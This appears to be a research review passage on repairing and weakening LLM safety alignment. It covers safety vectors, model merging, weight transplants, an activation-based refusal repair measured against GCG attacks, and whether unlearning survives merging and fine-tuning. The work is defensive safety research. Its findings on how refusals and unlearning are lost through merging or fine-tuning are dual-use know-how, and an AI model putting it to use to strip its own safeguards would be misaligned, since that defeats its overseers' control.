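Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the damage from fine-tuning as a move backwards along the safety vector s, which adding s cancels. Their results do not establish this, because adding a vector that makes a model refuse should reduce harmful answers even if fine-tuning had weakened refusals through quite different weights.

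Later methods try to limit unnecessary changes to the model. *LSSF* (2026) adds only the main components of the safety vector, and *EnchTable* (2025) scales the vector to limit interference with the model's other skills. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) combines a task vector with adjustments to the model's activations. On one set of harmful requests, the task vector alone cut Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 42.4% to 24.9%, and the full method cut it to 11.8%. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports no harmful answers from a repaired Llama-2 7B, the same result as two earlier methods.

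A developer can also average a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) finds that this reduces the loss of safety while improving performance on the new task. According to *Model Merging*, developers use the same kind of average to recover general skills, such as following instructions, in a language model fine-tuned on animal sounds.

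### When merging weakens or distorts safety

Including one misaligned model in a merge can also compromise the safety of the merged model. Hammoud and colleagues showed this in 2024, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026).

Even merging a chat model with its own base model weakens its safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to around the base models' level. Scores on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

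The flat WMDP scores suggest that instruction and safety training had left this knowledge in place. The paper also argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. That does not follow from these scores, because a merge could combine the chat model's ability to follow instructions with the base model's weaker refusals.

Choudhary and colleagues tested whether two safety edits survive being merged. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to grade how harmful a medical request is and another to refuse harmful requests, then merged the two copies, counting each equally. TIES, one of their merging methods, keeps the largest weight changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should rise or fall. DARE-TIES drops some changes at random and enlarges the rest before applying TIES. The figures are percentages.

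| Model | Requests graded correctly | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged model kept refusal but lost grading. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.011), but the refusal vector was four to five times longer in each layer. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the longer vector dominated the merge.

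Length may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained the refusal model on a dataset as small as the grading model's, the plain average still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly. Averaging halves the grading vector, which might be enough to break grading by itself. Merging the grading model with its parent would test this, because it would halve the vector without adding refusals.

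The grading score also depends on the format of the answer. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, so a score near zero suggests that the model usually gives no valid grade. Cao and colleagues found that models whose refusals had weakened still recognised harm internally, and the same might be true of the merged models.

### Transplanting parts of a safety edit

Replacing selected weights in a base model with those of its safety-trained version adds only part of the task vector. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with two pairs of models that have 7 or 8 billion weights. They compared attention weights with the weights of the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. They tested the hybrids on requests that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered.

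In every comparison, transplanting the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting the attention weights. In a larger check on the pair based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the MLP hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful requests and the attention hybrid refused 8. The MLP hybrid also wrongly refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

The comparison favours the MLP layers because they hold about seven times as many weights as the attention layers in this Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B, they hold about four times as many. A fairer test would transplant equal amounts of change from each type of layer.

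Comparisons between groups of four MLP layers do not have this problem, since the groups are the same size. Layers 8–11 restored the most refusals in the larger check, but they restored only 13, and layers 20–23 restored 11. Zong and colleagues then added groups one at a time, choosing the group that helped most at each step. Refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 when they added the last group.

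These effects are not additive. Layers 16–19 alone restored at most 7 refusals, but adding them to layers 8–11 restored 16 more than layers 8–11 did alone. The safety-trained model refused all 100 requests by construction, and the separate MLP and attention transplants restored at most 69 of those refusals in total. The other 31 or more must depend on both sets of weights together or on weights outside them.

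### Restoring refusals without retraining

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, build a repair from a model's activations instead of subtracting one model from another. They find a refusal direction r by comparing the original chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then change a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

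W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W,

where α sets the strength and Π keeps only the output directions most active on harmful requests. If a layer's output was h, it becomes

h + α(rᵀΠh)r.

The update therefore adds little to outputs that lie mostly outside those directions, which should spare harmless requests.

The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the repair. The first pair of columns covers GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to each request. The second pair covers harmful requests from the model's own field. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of everyday instructions wrongly refused.

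| Model | GCG before | GCG after | Own field before | Own field after | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31 | 6 | 28.8 | 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 66 | 43 | 17.0 | 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62 | 47 | 8.5 | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36 | 0 | 20.0 | 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66 | 1 | 71.8 | 7.0 | +1.3 |

SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers to preserve safety, raised false refusals by 15.0 points on average across the same models. But everyday instructions are an easy test, because few resemble harmful requests.

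The three Llama-2 models already refused every plain harmful request in a standard test, so the repair mainly strengthened their refusals under attack and within their own fields.

Chhabra and colleagues also looked for the source of the damage in the medical Llama-2 model. The layer they repaired contributed about a quarter less along the refusal direction than it had in the original model. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. The repair compensated for the weaker signal without correcting it in the earlier layers. An update can therefore restore a behaviour without reversing the change that weakened it.

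### Does separability reveal a mask?

Being able to add and subtract refusals as a unit is poor evidence that a safety edit leaves the underlying model unchanged. It suggests that the rest of the model works without refusals, which makes the edit look superficial. Ordinary refusal training, which is shallow by design, probably does leave the underlying model unchanged.

Maths and coding skills can also be added to a model as changes to its weights. The repaired maths model of Bhardwaj and colleagues has the weights θ_chat + m + 0.5s, where m is the change from maths training and s is the safety vector. If being addable meant that refusals were superficial, the gain in maths would be superficial too. Ilharco and colleagues could likewise subtract recognition skills that CLIP had before they fine-tuned it.

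Anyone who has both the original and the edited model can also reverse any edit exactly, however deep it is. For example, adding the original model's weights minus a reference model's weights to the reference model restores every forgotten fact, because the added vector carries the facts. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) similarly describes safety vectors as relocating alignment that a post-trained model already has. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence of what the damaged model still contained.

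Being hard to separate doesn't show that an edit is deep either. The harm-grading edit changed the weights less than the refusal edit did, but it was the one that disappeared in the merge. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that safe and useful directions overlap, which can make refusal edits hard to isolate too.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced fine-tuned CLIP models with linear approximations. This made subtracting skills work better but lowered accuracy after adding skills. How easily a skill can be removed can therefore depend on how the model combines weight changes, even when the task vectors are the same.

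### Merging an unlearned model with its relatives

A more direct experiment is to merge an unlearned model with a related model and check whether the removed knowledge returns. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ForgetMark*, for a different purpose. They made Mistral-7B unlearn its answers to 100 questions so that its owner could later recognise copies by their missing answers. They then merged the unlearned model with Mistral's instruction-tuned version, which had not been through the unlearning. The table gives the percentage of answers that remained suppressed.

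| Unlearned model's share of the merge | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 99 | 100 |
| 30% | 89 | 100 |
| 20% | 11 | 100 |
| 10% | 2 | 100 |

The forgetting looks durable, partly because the test is lenient. The probability version of the test counts an answer as suppressed if the model gives it a probability below 0.001. Unlearning had pushed the typical probability down to about 10⁻¹⁷, so an answer could become a trillion times more likely and still count as suppressed.

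As a rough calculation, suppose an answer's probability was 0.66 before unlearning, the average that Xu and colleagues report for a similar Qwen model, and that its logarithm changes linearly with the unlearned model's share of the merge. The probability would then stay below 0.001 until that share fell to about 17%. The observed change came between 30% and 20%, so extreme suppression could explain most of the edit's durability under task arithmetic. TIES may preserve the edit further because it averages only changes in the same direction, so a large change in one model can survive at nearly full strength.

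The same edit wore off under fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. By the probability test, 87% of the answers were still suppressed after 1,000 steps, but only 23% were after 20,000. The conversations may have contained some of the answers, and a probability above 0.001 does not mean that the model would give the answer. Even so, an edit that holds up well in a merge can fade during ordinary training.

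Image models show a similar pattern. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) merged one CLIP model that had forgotten ships with another that had forgotten aeroplanes. The merged model had forgotten both and did worse on most other classes. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) merges image generators that have each unlearned a different concept, arguing that these models share a low-loss basin.

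When an unlearned model is merged with one that still has the removed knowledge, the forgetting may survive for a reason unrelated to the depth of the edit. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) finds that merging preserves knowledge the models share but interferes with knowledge only one of them has. After unlearning, the other model may be the only one that can still use the knowledge, so merging tends to lose it even if it remains hidden in the unlearned model.

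Matching a reference model's scores does not show that an edit is deep either. *NegMerge* (2024) unlearns by subtracting a merged task vector. On CIFAR-10, its scores on several measures of accuracy and privacy differed from a retrained classifier's by an average of only 1.07 points. But SCRUB also came close to the reference model in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, and its forgetting was still easy to reverse.

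If the removed knowledge did return in these merges, it could have come from the partner. A cleaner test needs a partner that never had the knowledge, which none of these experiments used. The pretrained model behind TOFU would serve. Let P be the pretrained weights, m the change that taught the model about the authors, and e the unlearning edit. Mixing the unlearned model with the pretrained one gives

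P + t(m + e),

where t is the unlearned model's share. As t falls, the memory and the edit weaken together. If the answers reappear at some t, they must have come from m, since P never contained them. If they do not, the memory may simply have faded as fast as the suppression.
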